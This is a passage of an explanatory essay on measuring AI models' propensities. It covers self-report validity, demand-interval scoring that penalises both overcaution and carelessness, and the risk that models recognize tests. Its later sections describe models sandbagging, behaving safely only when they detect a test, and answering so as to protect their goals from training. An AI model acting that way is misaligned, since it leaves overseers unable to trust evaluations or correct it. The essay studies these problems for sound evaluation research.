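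| Guardedness | Cautious, refuse ambiguous requests | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .51 |

With only 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise, but the average self-report correlation is estimated more precisely, with a 95 percent interval from −.07 to .18. Guardedness matters most for safety, and raters agreed well about which models were guarded, but the models' self-descriptions did not predict those ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average.

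Checking self-reports only against AI judges' ratings can make a scale look valid when human ratings give it little support. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with the AI ratings but only .18 with the human ones.

Self-report is therefore much less promising for models than for people as a way to keep ability out of scores. Even if models' scores didn't depend on ability, they would be of little use for predicting behavior.

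Models do much better on tests with right and wrong answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave five such tests to six models. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for people in the tests' original studies. These scores show that the models could identify good ways of handling emotions, but not that they would handle an upset user well. The distinction between maximal and typical performance applies to models at least as strongly as to people.

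### Tendencies and capabilities

AI researchers call a model's behavioral tendencies its propensities. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released 28 rubrics for scoring test items, along with banks of synthetic items and annotated "demand intervals". An interval has a lower and an upper limit, which suits a tendency better than a single level of difficulty because a model can be too cautious as well as too careless. On a mathematics question, by contrast, more ability makes a correct answer more likely.

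A simple way to express this is to multiply two curves, one that rises at the lower limit and one that falls at the upper limit:

chance of a good response = L(3 × (level − lower)) × L(3 × (upper − level))

Here L(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the curve used in most IRT models. Suppose a request calls for a level of caution between −1 and 1. A model at 0 has a 91 percent chance of responding well, but a model at 2 or −2 has a 5 percent chance. A benchmark that counted only refusals of harmful requests would give the model at 2 the best score.

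Correcting a safety score for excessive caution doesn't by itself remove the effect of capability, because the score also depends on whether the model understands the request. The Grok models gave fewer unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali than in English, which might be because they understood the requests less well. Zhang and colleagues checked for this and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2 percent of answers. Correcting for these changed the failure rate by less than one percentage point. The check could still miss a model that misunderstood a request and politely refused it, but it has an advantage over subtracting a capability score because it tests for the specific way low capability could make a model seem safe.

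Researchers can also describe situations to models instead of asking models about themselves. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026), in *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, turned established psychological questionnaires into situational judgment tests for models. But changing the format may change what the test measures. In Contreras's study, multiple-choice scenarios and direct questions about the same tendency produced unrelated rankings of the models (an average correlation of −.07).

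For social intelligence, observing what people do worked somewhat better than paper tests. Observation is easier with models because researchers can collect thousands of responses to realistic requests at little cost. The main difficulty is making sure that models behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

### Models that recognize a test

Job applicants fake personality tests because they want the job, and more able applicants are probably somewhat better at faking. A model may also respond differently if it detects a test, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that it may "sandbag", or deliberately underperform.

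A model's reasons for answering as it does could be quite unlike an applicant's. Developers use a model's responses during training to change how it behaves, so a model that understood this might give whatever answers would protect its current goals, whether good or bad.

If more capable models recognize tests more often, they could score higher on safety benchmarks even when they are no safer in ordinary use. Suppose two models each behave safely on 70 percent of requests in ordinary use, and always behave safely when they recognize a test. If the less capable model recognizes 10 percent of the test prompts, it scores 73 percent (10 + .70 × 90). If the more capable model recognizes 60 percent, it scores 88 percent (60 + .70 × 40), which is 15 points higher even though the two are equally safe in ordinary use.

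There is some indirect evidence that more capable models recognize tests more often. Contreras cites earlier research in which models' bias toward socially desirable answers increased with their capability. But a model can give such answers without recognizing a test, so this doesn't establish that recognition itself increases.

Subtracting capability from the scores would remove only part of the effect of test recognition, because models that recognize tests more often than their capability predicts would still look safer than they are.

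Faking is potentially a more serious problem for safety benchmarks than for personality tests. When job applicants fake, personality tests seem to predict job performance almost as well, perhaps because the ability to work out what an employer wants is also useful at work. A model's ability to work out which answers a safety test rewards has no similar benefit if the model behaves safely only during the test.
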